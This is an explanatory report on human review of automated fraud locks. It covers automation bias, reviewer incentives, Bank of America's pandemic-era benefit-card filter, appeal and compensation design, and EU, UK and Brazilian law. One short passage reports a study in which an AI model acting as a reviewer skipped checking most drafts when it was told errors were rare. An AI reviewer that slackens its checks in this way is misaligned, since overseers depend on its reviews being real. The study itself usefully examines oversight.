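*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) offers some evidence from lending. In its field experiment, people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation, but only some of them could see the main factors behind it. Those who could see the factors didn't overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026),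 Lu explained that following the algorithm was usually right and that evaluators who disagreed too much made worse decisions. The gains came from a few cases in which an evaluator noticed that the algorithm's factors contradicted each other.

### What reviewers do with machine verdicts

The closest recent study to fraud review comes from a security operations centre, the team that investigates an organisation's security alerts. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for the centre at a large university that gathered evidence on each alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real alerts between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of the text in 98 of their reports, but changed the verdict in 36 and deleted the recommended action in 34.

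These analysts did not simply accept the assistant's output. It is harder to tell whether they were right, because nobody independent checked the answers and the analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant. They flatly disagreed with it in seven cases, only one of which was a clear mistake by the AI. They also never added an action that the assistant hadn't recommended, so these reviews might not have caught the error if it had underrated an attack.

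*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) used cases with known answers. It gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from the centre's own alarms and asked whether each alarm was true or false, and why. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the real cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. A bank that requires analysts to write down their reasons should therefore not treat a confident explanation as proof that the analyst understood the case.

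In a much larger experiment, professionals often disagreed with the software, but this did not filter out its discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. People might take more care with real applicants than they did in the experiment.

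None of these studies observed fraud analysts deciding whether to lock real customers' accounts. Most work on human oversight either tests people on artificial tasks or is theoretical, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

### Judging the case before seeing the score

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. An analyst who confirms a wrongful lock makes the first error.

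It is uncertain how strongly this well-known bias affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting it used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. When experts did a task from their own job, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent.

Reviewers may also become less attentive as the software improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI systems of different quality, and those with the better AI put in less effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar effect when the reviewers were AI models. When the researchers told the reviewing model that 3% of the drafts contained errors, although the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they gave it the true figure, it looked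 something up in every review. A bank that replaces its second human reviewer with a second AI may therefore have the same problem.

One remedy is to have the analyst judge the case before she sees the AI's score. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining a person's independent judgement with the AI's gave more accurate results than showing the person the AI's advice. Its data came from several tasks, including one that involved detecting deception in hotel reviews.

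A bank's analyst could look at the new phone number, the payment and the customer's history, and record "release", "keep locked" or "unsure" before the software shows her the score. A colleague would then review any disagreement. The analyst would still know that something had flagged the case, because it is in her queue. Mixing in a few cases that raised no alert would weaken that hint, and might reveal some attacks the software missed.

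People can also make too little use of a machine's verdict. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a radiology experiment in which showing doctors an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The paper concludes that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the doctor or the AI alone than to an AI-assisted doctor. For account locks, this is a reason to set the rule for combining the AI's and the analyst's judgements in advance rather than leave it to the analyst in each case.

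### Giving reviewers information the detector lacked

An analyst who sees only a score of 87 has no basis for disagreeing with it. Agarwal and colleagues found that doctors did improve when they received more information about the patient. The university analysts also had the advantage of more information. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant had called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same type of network connection, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

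Interviews suggest that such cases are common. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 security practitioners, who complained of very high false alarm rates. But most of these alarms were what the researchers call benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for and the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, such as a security scan the company had scheduled. A better detector of the same behaviour would still raise these alarms, though a calendar of scheduled scans might prevent them.

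The best data on the value of extra information come from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI decided every application alone. The company then brought loan officers back to make the final decision after an online interview of about 30 minutes. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers added value on average. They added more when their notes recorded information the model lacked, such as a family's willingness to help or the story behind a lawsuit, and less when they asked for financial data the AI had already processed.

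These are correlations, and fraudsters lie in interviews more readily than most borrowers do, but the lesson still applies to fraud review. An analyst adds most by gathering new information, for instance by phoning the customer or checking with the employer that a large deposit is a salary. Rereading the data behind the score is much less useful.

Explanations from the software can help or harm human review. In a scam-spotting experiment reported in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), people were right 95.1% of the time without AI explanations and 93.5% with them, not a significant difference. The task may have been too easy to leave much room for improvement. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the case alone.

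In a study by Banstola and colleagues, analysts distrusted an AI assistant's written summaries of database results, even accurate ones, and used the assistant on only three alerts in roughly the first four weeks. Use rose sharply after the researchers attached screenshots of the original database pages, which made the summaries easier to check. A bank could likewise show the analyst the login record beside any sentence about it.

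### False alarms, time limits and one-sided blame

Long runs of false alarms push reviewers toward dismissing alerts, the opposite of automation bias. If only 4.5% of alerts are right, an analyst may review 20 honest callers before she reaches an attacker, and by then she expects to press "release". *Counting the Bandages* cites visual search research in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the exhaustion from repeated false alarms as "alarm burnout".

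In earlier interviews for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, however, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) concluded that false alarms were not a significant problem for the centres they studied. They also found that managers and analysts disagreed about what the problems were, so a bank that wants to identify its own problems should ask both.

Time targets are a more familiar cause of weak review. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms in government, discussed automatic bans of online accounts with the Financial Times. He said reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). In the Chinese lending data, officers added less value at peak hours, around national holidays, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. In July 2024 the lender began to judge them on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. Pressure to hit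 targets then did less harm, but tiredness and distrust of the algorithm did more, so better targets don't make up for too few staff.

Blame is the hardest of these problems to fix, because it changes what is sensible for the analyst. If a case has a 5% chance of being an attack, the bank should release the account, since the threshold for a lock is 13%. But if the analyst would be reprimanded for a missed attack and nobody traces wrongful locks back to her, she is safer keeping every account locked. In a survey reported in SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, half of organisations held the human decision-maker accountable when an AI's security recommendation failed. *Don't blame me* (2026) warns that an overseer with little real control can become a scapegoat.

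The bank can give analysts written authority to release any account below the threshold, and treat a release that followed the rule as correct even if the customer later proves to be a thief. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that overruling the system should not harm a reviewer's career, and that someone should review decisions that agree with the system as well as those that overrule it. Both are sensible principles, but nobody seems to have tested them on fraud teams.

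Planted test cases address both boredom and blame. The bank adds old cases with known answers, including wrongful locks, to the analyst's queue and counts how many she gets right. She then sees attacks more often than she otherwise would, and she gets credit for freeing honest customers. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of her accuracy, though. If she correctly releases 30 of 40 honest customers, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, according to work cited in *Counting the Bandages*, so real past cases are better than invented ones.

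### A second reviewer for harsh measures

A freeze or a closure can do enough damage to justify two reviewers. If each wrongly confirms 5% of honest cases and they judge independently, both will be wrong in 0.25% of such cases. If the second sees the first one's decision and copies it half the time, both will be wrong in 2.6%, about ten times as many. The second reviewer should therefore decide before reading the first one's notes. Using a different source also helps, because two people looking at the same mixed-up name will make the same mistake.

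Requiring two votes lets more attackers through. If each reviewer independently recognises 90% of attacks, both recognise only 81%. The bank can avoid most of this drop by keeping a short hold in place while a third person settles any disagreement.

Little direct evidence supports using second reviewers in fraud work, but lawmakers have adopted the idea elsewhere. Once the relevant part of the EU AI Act takes effect, two competent people will have to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone can act on it. The rule has exceptions, mainly for the police and border control.

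### What EU and UK law require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists the exceptions, which are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

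The Dutch data protection authority applied this rule to account locks in August 2026, when it fined the ride-hailing company Uber €825 million. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, even the temporary suspensions counted as automated decisions, because no human took part and the drivers couldn't earn money. Uber told Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently removed a driver for fraud without human review. Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), so the reasoning may be overturned.

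Adding a person at the end doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score to a lender that then refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned credit, and it's unclear how far courts will extend the ruling to fraud. But Article 22 could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks if the banks' staff approve nearly every lock based on those scores.

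The UK moved in the other direction on 5 February 2026, when new Articles 22A to 22D replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British bank may now let software on its own lock an account, as long as the bank provides those safeguards, which include human intervention on request. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A lock triggered by a failed voiceprint check may therefore need the customer's explicit consent or another narrow justification, while one triggered by an unusual payment would not.

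Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations apply this idea inconsistently. Ministers could still define "meaningful" in regulations, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*.

The EU AI Act sets the most detailed duty of human oversight, but it doesn't cover most bank fraud detectors. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, disregard and stop them, and can stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes credit scoring but explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A system that monitors workers,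 or one that a public authority uses to withdraw benefits, can still be high-risk. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law described by Cooley came into force on 27 July and postponed them. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

The duty is modest even where it applies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for requiring makers to enable awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk itself. The maker of a detector doesn't set the analysts' targets or decide who is blamed for mistakes.

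### The case against requiring human review

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 40 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they can't. Such a policy then shields a faulty system from scrutiny, because the agency can point to the human reviewer, the vendor can say that its product only advises, and nobody has to show that the algorithm was fit for use. Green would require agencies to justify the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. Walter (2023) similarly recommends human overseers only where they have proved effective in preventing harm.

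Experiments support the part of the argument about cover, since people seem to trust a system more when a human is involved, whether or not the human improves it. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human made people more willing to use an automated decision but made the decisions less accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large European savings bank and found that customers were more likely to follow an AI's investment advice when a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice.

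Recent evidence suggests that people can oversee algorithms effectively in some settings. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which child-protection workers saw an algorithm's predictions while deciding which cases to investigate. They shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions. The researchers' projections suggest that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. This is weaker evidence of effective oversight, because the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, found that the scores had no detectable effect, so judges may simply have ignored them.

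Supporters of oversight rules sometimes suggest counting how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations, and *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses this rate to judge whether review of welfare decisions is nominal. A rate near zero suggests that it is, unless the software is nearly always right. A high rate is little evidence that review works, since the professionals who rejected 45% of their advice still did not stop the discrimination.

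A bank can meet Green's demand for evidence more directly. Before launch, it can take several hundred past cases in which it later learned whether the threat was real, have analysts review them under normal time limits, and compare the cost of their decisions with the cost of the software's decisions without review. If the analysts do no better, the bank should change what they see or how long they have, or limit the software to shorter holds. Until a test shows that the analysts do better, the bank shouldn't tell customers or regulators that human review protects customers.

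## Telling the user, hearing the appeal and restoring access

Even careful reviewers will confirm some wrongful locks, so locked-out customers need a way to appeal. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Bank of America began locking unemployment benefit accounts in bulk before it had built an appeal process.

### Bank of America's benefit cards

In 2020 Bank of America paid out unemployment and other benefits for 12 US states, including California, on prepaid debit cards. When a cardholder reported a transaction they hadn't made, staff looked into it. They might compare its location with the cardholder's home, check cash machine footage or contact the cardholder, according to the CFPB's 2022 consent order against the bank. Reports surged that summer. On 28 September 2020 the bank brought in an automated filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected the claim without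 further investigation and froze the account. (An error delayed some of the autumn's freezes until December.)

The filter seems to have been a short list of rules, with no machine learning. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025) describes the first indicator, which matched any claim that a thief had used the card's PIN. That covered every reported theft from a cash machine, so cardholders set off the filter just by reporting such a theft to the bank.

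The bank did have a serious fraud problem. According to ABC7 News, it explained that impostors were collecting benefits in other people's names, spending the money, and then reporting their own spending as theft to get the money back. The bank also admitted that it had turned down many legitimate cardholders. In an internal presentation from September 2020, it acknowledged that identifying the frauds would take a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

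The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims from people it considered wrongly denied, all rejected by the bank on the filter alone. The order doesn't give the number of fraudulent claims the filter stopped, so its precision is unknown. As a rough estimate of what investigating would have cost, suppose the filter also caught one fraudulent claim for every wrongly rejected one, and each claim takes an hour to investigate. Completing those 376,000 hours of work in about 180 working days would have taken about 325 investigators, each spending 80% of an eight-hour shift on claims. At $50 per paid hour, they would have cost about $24 million. Finding and training them during a pandemic would have been hard, and there may have been far more fraudulent claims than this, but the bank later paid almost ten times the estimated cost in fines.

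In California, the letters rejecting claims didn't mention the freeze. From December the bank sent a separate letter about the freeze, but only several days after the account had stopped working, and some people never got one. Cardholders who rang spent hours on the phone, and some were wrongly told that the state had ordered the freeze.

To get their accounts back, cardholders generally had to prove their identity to California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which ran the benefits. The bank said EDD was better placed to check. But in July 2020 EDD had about 1,400 staff to handle 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it was resolving 1% of calls. If every call had a 1% chance of success, a cardholder would have needed 69 calls for a 50% chance of getting help. The bank had met with EDD dozens of times that summer but hadn't told it about the filter.

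Until 18 March 2021, the bank made one exception to the EDD requirement, waiving it for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. So the bank could restore access without EDD, but did so only for people who had someone influential complain for them.

Everyone else went weeks or months without benefits, and the bank refused new payments into the frozen accounts. Some cardholders lost their homes or cars. The bank also ran the filter over old claims and took back money it had paid on more than 11,000 that it had already investigated and accepted.

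### From freeze to lock

In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with ordinary locks, which it called blocks. Owners could lift a block by proving their identity to the bank. In theory they could lift the earlier freezes by proving their identity too, but only through an agency that hardly anyone could reach.

This gave people a way to regain access to their accounts but didn't help them recover the stolen money. The bank doubted their claims about who had made the withdrawals, and a passport couldn't settle that. The bank kept rejecting claims based on the filter alone until 8 June 2021, after a federal judge had ordered it to stop. According to Courthouse News, the judge found the cardholders likely to win their argument that the bank had failed to investigate in good faith.

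The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021) is more practical than most court orders, probably because the bank and the cardholders' lawyers drafted it together. It barred the bank from considering the filter's result when investigating a claim and required it to reopen the claims it had closed based on that result alone. It also set rules for notices, phone lines and interim payments that another bank could copy.

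The CFPB's July 2022 order bars Bank of America from rejecting a benefit cardholder's claim, or freezing the account, solely because of an automated filter. The bank must normally let California cardholders prove their identity to it directly, including at a branch. It also had to assess how it would cope with another surge. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million (CFPB, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined it another $125 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. The CFPB wrote its order to last at least five years. The OCC ended its own order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*).

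On 18 August 2026 a judge sent the main claims in the cardholders' lawsuit, which covers more than 100,000 Californians, to trial and let them seek punitive damages, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), a statement by Altshuler Berzon, one of the cardholders' law firms. The bank argues that nobody can reliably separate the legitimate cardholders in the case from the criminals, so further relief would also reward fraud (American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*). That is a reasonable objection to paying everyone automatically, but a poor defence of the filter, because the bank had stopped doing the investigations that might have told the two groups apart.

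### A notice the customer can answer

Under the injunction, the bank had to tell the owner of a newly blocked account within one business day by email and within three by post. The notice had to give the reason for the block, the steps for proving identity and what would happen if the owner did nothing. A bank that uses software to lock accounts can have the same software notify owners within seconds. If the bank suspects a takeover, it should use contact details that were on file before the suspicious activity began.

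Bank of America's rejection letter said the account or the claim had been "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity" and invited the cardholder to appeal by asking the bank to reopen the claim and sending any supporting documents. It didn't say what the documents needed to show. The bank had actually rejected the claim because it involved a PIN, which no document could change.

Trying to write down the reason is therefore a useful test of a rule. If the bank can't name a fact that an honest customer could dispute or explain, the rule may be good enough to start an investigation, but the bank shouldn't use it to decide the case.

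Vague reasons for a lock also waste time. Dana, the customer with £300 in her only account, might send a payslip when the bank wanted to know about a new phone. If the bank takes four days to tell her about the mistake, the misunderstanding costs her £60.

### An appeal route outside the account

A locked-out customer often can't use the app's message service, so there has to be another way to appeal. Bank of America's California cardholders could report a theft only by phone. From September to November 2020, they waited over an hour on average to reach the one team that could take the report. That team was closed on Sundays, although the bank advertised help around the clock.

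The injunction required a free 24-hour phone line for people with blocked accounts, with staff trained to check identities and resolve disputes over blocks. The average wait could be no more than five minutes 90% of the time. If a caller couldn't prove their identity by phone, staff had to tell them immediately that they could prove it at a branch. Callers who fail a phone check, including honest ones, are the most likely to give up.

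Some online services allow limited access to the account instead. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lets banned users log in to reach an appeal form, delete their account and export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. It also warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

Keeping the login open makes sense when the company objects to something the owner did. If the company suspects that someone has stolen the password, that person could log in too, so the restricted screen should accept an appeal but show no personal data until the owner proves their identity without using the password.

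### A new decision by a fixed date

The appeal should go to someone who didn't confirm the lock and who has the power to lift it. If the appeal is about whether the software was right, the injunction's ban on considering the filter's result is worth copying. The reviewer can look at the transactions and the customer's answer instead.

Bank of America's card agreement let a freeze continue until the bank had completed an investigation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2023). Once the filter had replaced the investigations, the agreement put no limit on how long a freeze could last. The deadline should be a set number of days from the appeal, and basic access should return if it is missed, as with a late review.

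Reviewers can meet short deadlines when locks are rare. Suppose a bank locks 50 accounts a day, 20 of the owners appeal, and each appeal takes 45 minutes to review. Three reviewers can handle those 15 hours of work a day. But if a faulty rule locks 2,000 accounts and 800 owners appeal, the same three people would need more than six weeks to review the appeals, even with no other work. The bank should then suspend the rule and offer everyone it locked out a quick identity check, without waiting for them to appeal.

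### Money for essentials in the meantime

If the bank suspects only one deposit, it can hold that sum and leave the rest available, as the CFPB required of Wells Fargo. This doesn't help a customer who has no other money.

The bank could then release a small allowance. Suppose it lets Dana withdraw £75 a week during the appeal, and this saves her £70 of the £105 a week that the lock costs her in borrowing and late fees. If the money is hers, the allowance costs the bank nothing. If it's stolen, £75 is gone. With p as the chance that it is stolen, the allowance is worth paying when:

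75p < 70(1 − p)

This holds as long as p is below about 48%. The bank would lock her account for two weeks if p is above 30%, so in many cases it should both lock the account and pay the allowance. These figures are invented, but an allowance will usually pass this test because the possible loss is small and the customer needs the first few pounds most. A fraudster with 500 accounts could collect 500 allowances, so the bank should check identity first and pay only one per person.

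When a bank suspects an account takeover, it can keep paying the landlord and energy company the customer has paid for years, since a thief gains nothing from those payments. It can also help the customer redirect money that hasn't arrived yet. The injunction, for example, required Bank of America to tell blocked cardholders that they could ask EDD to send future benefits by paper cheque.

US law gives customers a form of interim access to money they report stolen. If a bank needs more than ten business days to investigate a disputed transfer, it has to credit the customer with the amount until it finishes. The customer can't use that credit while locked out of the account, so the bank has to deal with the lock as well as the claim.

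Bank of America objected that reopening the rejected claims would "put staggering amounts of money back into the hands of criminals", as ABC7 News reports. The injunction partly addressed this concern by requiring cardholders who hadn't yet proved their identity to do so before they could get credit. If they didn't do so within 45 days, the bank could reject the claim. This would stop many impostors who had applied in someone else's name, but the bank could discover that a real cardholder had lied about a withdrawal only by investigating.

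### Repairing the damage

After the account is unlocked, the customer still has the late fees, and perhaps an eviction notice, from the time without access. The CFPB ordered Bank of America to refund the disputed transactions it had wrongly refused to cover and to pay each person a lump sum for the harm of losing access. Anyone who had lost more could claim a further payment by sending evidence to an independent administrator. The bank couldn't make people give up any legal rights in return for any of these payments.

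Combining a lump sum with individual claims suits losses that are small for most customers and large for a few. In the earlier example of 100 customers in Dana's position, all locked out for two weeks, 97 lose £220 each and three lose £6,220 each.

| Compensation | Total cost to the bank | The 97 customers | The three customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 to everyone | £40,000 | £180 too much | £5,820 too little |
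| £220 to everyone, plus proven extra losses | £40,000 | Fully covered | Fully covered |

The second scheme works this well only if all three customers claim and can prove their losses. Someone who has just lost her home may have no receipts, so the bank should accept less complete proof, such as a landlord's letter.

If an appeal shows that a rule was wrong, a bank should look up every case the rule decided, including those of customers who never appealed. Until at least December 2021, Bank of America corrected the 11,000 reversed payments only for cardholders who asked. A bank should also withdraw any warning about a wrongly flagged customer that it has shared with other banks, which may otherwise keep refusing her payments.

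### Legal deadlines in the US, the EU and Brazil

No common rule covers appeals against locks. The closest laws each deal with a different part of the problem.

Under US law, a bank has ten business days to investigate a disputed electronic transfer, or 45 calendar days if it gives provisional credit. The limit rises to 90 days in some cases, such as card purchases in shops, but not for cash machine withdrawals. The bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it. If it finds no error, it has three business days to explain. It also has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer. These deadlines don't help a customer whose account is locked with no transaction in dispute.

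The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services such as social networks and marketplaces to explain why they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. They must give the user a specific reason by the day the suspension starts and disclose whether they used automated means. Users of all but the smallest platforms then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and software alone can't decide the complaint. They can also go to a certified outside dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform must pay the body's fees but doesn't have to follow the decision.

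The Act doesn't apply to ordinary bank accounts. It probably also doesn't cover a lock imposed only because a stranger may have stolen the password, since the user hasn't broken any rule.

Brazil's rule is the closest to an appeal against a fraud detector. A bank in the Pix system can mark a customer as a suspected fraudster. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, the bank must then reject all of that customer's incoming and outgoing Pix payments except refunds, and the mark lasts five years. Other banks can see the mark when they look up an account before paying it.

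On 18 September 2026 the central bank gave customers a way to contest a mark. As O Dia's *BC altera regras do Pix e reforça medidas contra fraudes* (2026) explains, the bank responsible for the mark must answer a request for review within seven days, cancel the mark if nothing supports the suspicion any longer, and record its reasons. But the bank's duty to tell customers about a mark starts only on 1 February 2027, so until then some will discover it only when their payments start to fail.

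According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Forum Pix* (2025), a bank must reject a payment, instead of briefly holding it, only if its suspicion is well-founded. Without a record of the grounds for the suspicion, a reviewer can't tell whether it was well-founded.

Brazil has also extended the time for contesting a wrongly returned payment from 30 to 80 days. iG's *Pix* (2026) describes the scam behind this change. A criminal pays a shop, says it was a mistake and persuades the shopkeeper to send the money back as a new payment. The criminal then reports the original payment as fraud and may get the money back a second time. The person who reports a fraud isn't always the victim, so the bank has to hear from the recipient as well.

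| | US: disputed transfers | EU: online platform accounts | Brazil: customers marked as suspected fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the customer hears | Within three business days of a finding of no error | By the day the suspension starts | Duty to notify from February 2027 |
| Time to decide | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 days with provisional credit | No fixed number of days for the platform, usually 90 for the dispute body | Seven days |
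| Main protection | The bank has the burden of proof | Software alone can't decide a complaint | The bank must cancel a mark it can't support |

At £15 a day, a seven-day wait would cost Dana £105, ten business days £210 and 90 days £1,350, not counting the risk of eviction. Outside bodies can correct a bank's mistakes, but they are too slow to protect someone who has to pay rent this month. A bank should aim to resolve an appeal within Brazil's seven days, and on the same day if proof of identity would settle it.

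### How much to tell the customer

Banks have good reasons not to explain everything. A thief who learns what gave him away will change it, as he would a flagged voice. US law also forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported suspicious activity to the authorities, and in the UK a bank employee who reveals such a report may commit a crime if doing so is likely to harm an investigation.

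Whether giving customers specific reasons for a lock saves money depends on how often the locks are right. Suppose a specific reason gets each honest customer back into the account five days sooner, saving £75 each, and a missed attack costs £2,000. If 30 of every 100 locked accounts belong to honest customers, specific reasons save £2,250, but that saving is lost if the details help two of the 70 attackers succeed. If 87 of the 100 are honest, the saving is £6,525, and the details would have to help four of the 13 attackers succeed to cancel it out. A bank with an imprecise detector therefore has more reason to explain its locks, although it may be the least willing to reveal how the detector works.

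The bank can avoid much of this conflict by describing the event it is worried about without revealing how it detected the event. If a thief changed the phone number, he learns nothing new from a notice of the change, but the owner may be learning about it for the first time.

| What the bank suspects | What it can tell the customer | What it should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger controls the account | The phone number changed on 3 May, and someone then set up a £900 payment | Which signals made the login look unusual |
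| Incoming money is stolen | The bank is checking a £1,000 deposit and needs to know what it was for | Who complained, and which other accounts are involved |
| A reported theft is false | The date, place and amount of the withdrawal, and what evidence would help | How the bank recognises false claims |
| Money laundering | The account is restricted, what still works and how to ask for a review | Whether the bank has made or is considering a report |

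The injunction against Bank of America allowed something similar. The bank didn't have to reopen a claim if it had frozen the account after a separate investigation of that cardholder and had sent a notice of the freeze and of what the cardholder could do in response. The bank didn't have to disclose its evidence.

An honest customer has enough information to reply in the first three rows, but she may not in the last, because she doesn't know what she has to explain. Someone else then has to test the evidence for her. This could be a bank employee from outside the fraud team who can read the whole file, question the analyst and lift the restriction. The bank can tell the customer the result without revealing the file.

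An outside reviewer is more independent than an internal one. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can accept evidence in confidence and give the other side only an edited version or a summary. This lets it judge a bank's reasons even when the customer can't see all of them, but the customer still can't correct a mistake that the summary leaves out.

Staff may also label ordinary cases as secret to avoid writing a reason. The bank can discourage this by requiring a named officer to approve each secret case and renew the approval every week. When the legal reason for secrecy ends, the customer should get the explanation she would otherwise have had on the first day.

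## Measuring wrongful locks after launch

An appeal process corrects mistakes only for the customers who use it. If a bank judges its detector by the appeals it grants, it overlooks customers who were wrongly locked out and gave up.

### Why mistakes go unrecorded

When a bank lets a fraudulent payment through, it usually learns of the mistake because the victim complains. If it refuses a payment, no fraud takes place whether or not the customer was honest, so right and wrong refusals look the same in the bank's records.

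Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. In payments, the gap can cover most of the data. For *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud model for eBay on 2.06 million payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million unlabeled payments that older systems had blocked.

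Suppose a bank's customers make 1,000 deposit payments to new letting agencies each month, and 10 of these are fraudulent. The detector blocks 200 of the payments, including 8 of the fraudulent ones, so its precision is 4%. Ten customers whose blocked payments were legitimate complain and prove their case. If the bank counts the other 190 blocked payments as fraud, it will report a precision of 95%.

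### How retraining can entrench a mistake

The next detector may then be trained on those records. Including the two frauds that got through, the records show 192 frauds in 1,000 payments, or about 19%, when the true rate is 1%. The new detector would rate letting agencies as very risky and refuse more deposits, and the bank would record most of those refusals as fraud too.

Leaving the refused payments out of the training data avoids the false labels. But the new detector then has no examples of the payments the old one flagged, so it can't learn that 192 of those 200 were honest.

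Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, describe a similar problem in a system they tested on payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Once a new rule blocks payments, the company can't see the outcomes that would show whether the rule is right. Their system estimates those outcomes from payments that scored just below the blocking level and went through. This works only if payments on either side of that level are alike.

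Qu and colleagues had a language model write the formula that rewards or penalises the new detector for blocking those payments again. Including the blocked payments raised value-weighted precision by 2 to 5 percentage points on later data. But precision can only be measured on payments with known outcomes, so the test doesn't show whether the formula judged the blocked payments correctly.

Records of past locks can hide attackers among the accounts left open, as well as honest customers among those locked. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business tasks for AI agents, asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to find couriers who stole orders. The agent used the company's earlier decisions as its guide to who was a thief. Of the 203 couriers the company's risk software had deactivated, 199 were thieves, but so were 254 of the 456 it had warned and never deactivated. The agent's model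 closely matched those decisions, so it learned to treat many thieves as honest.

### Anthropic's account bans

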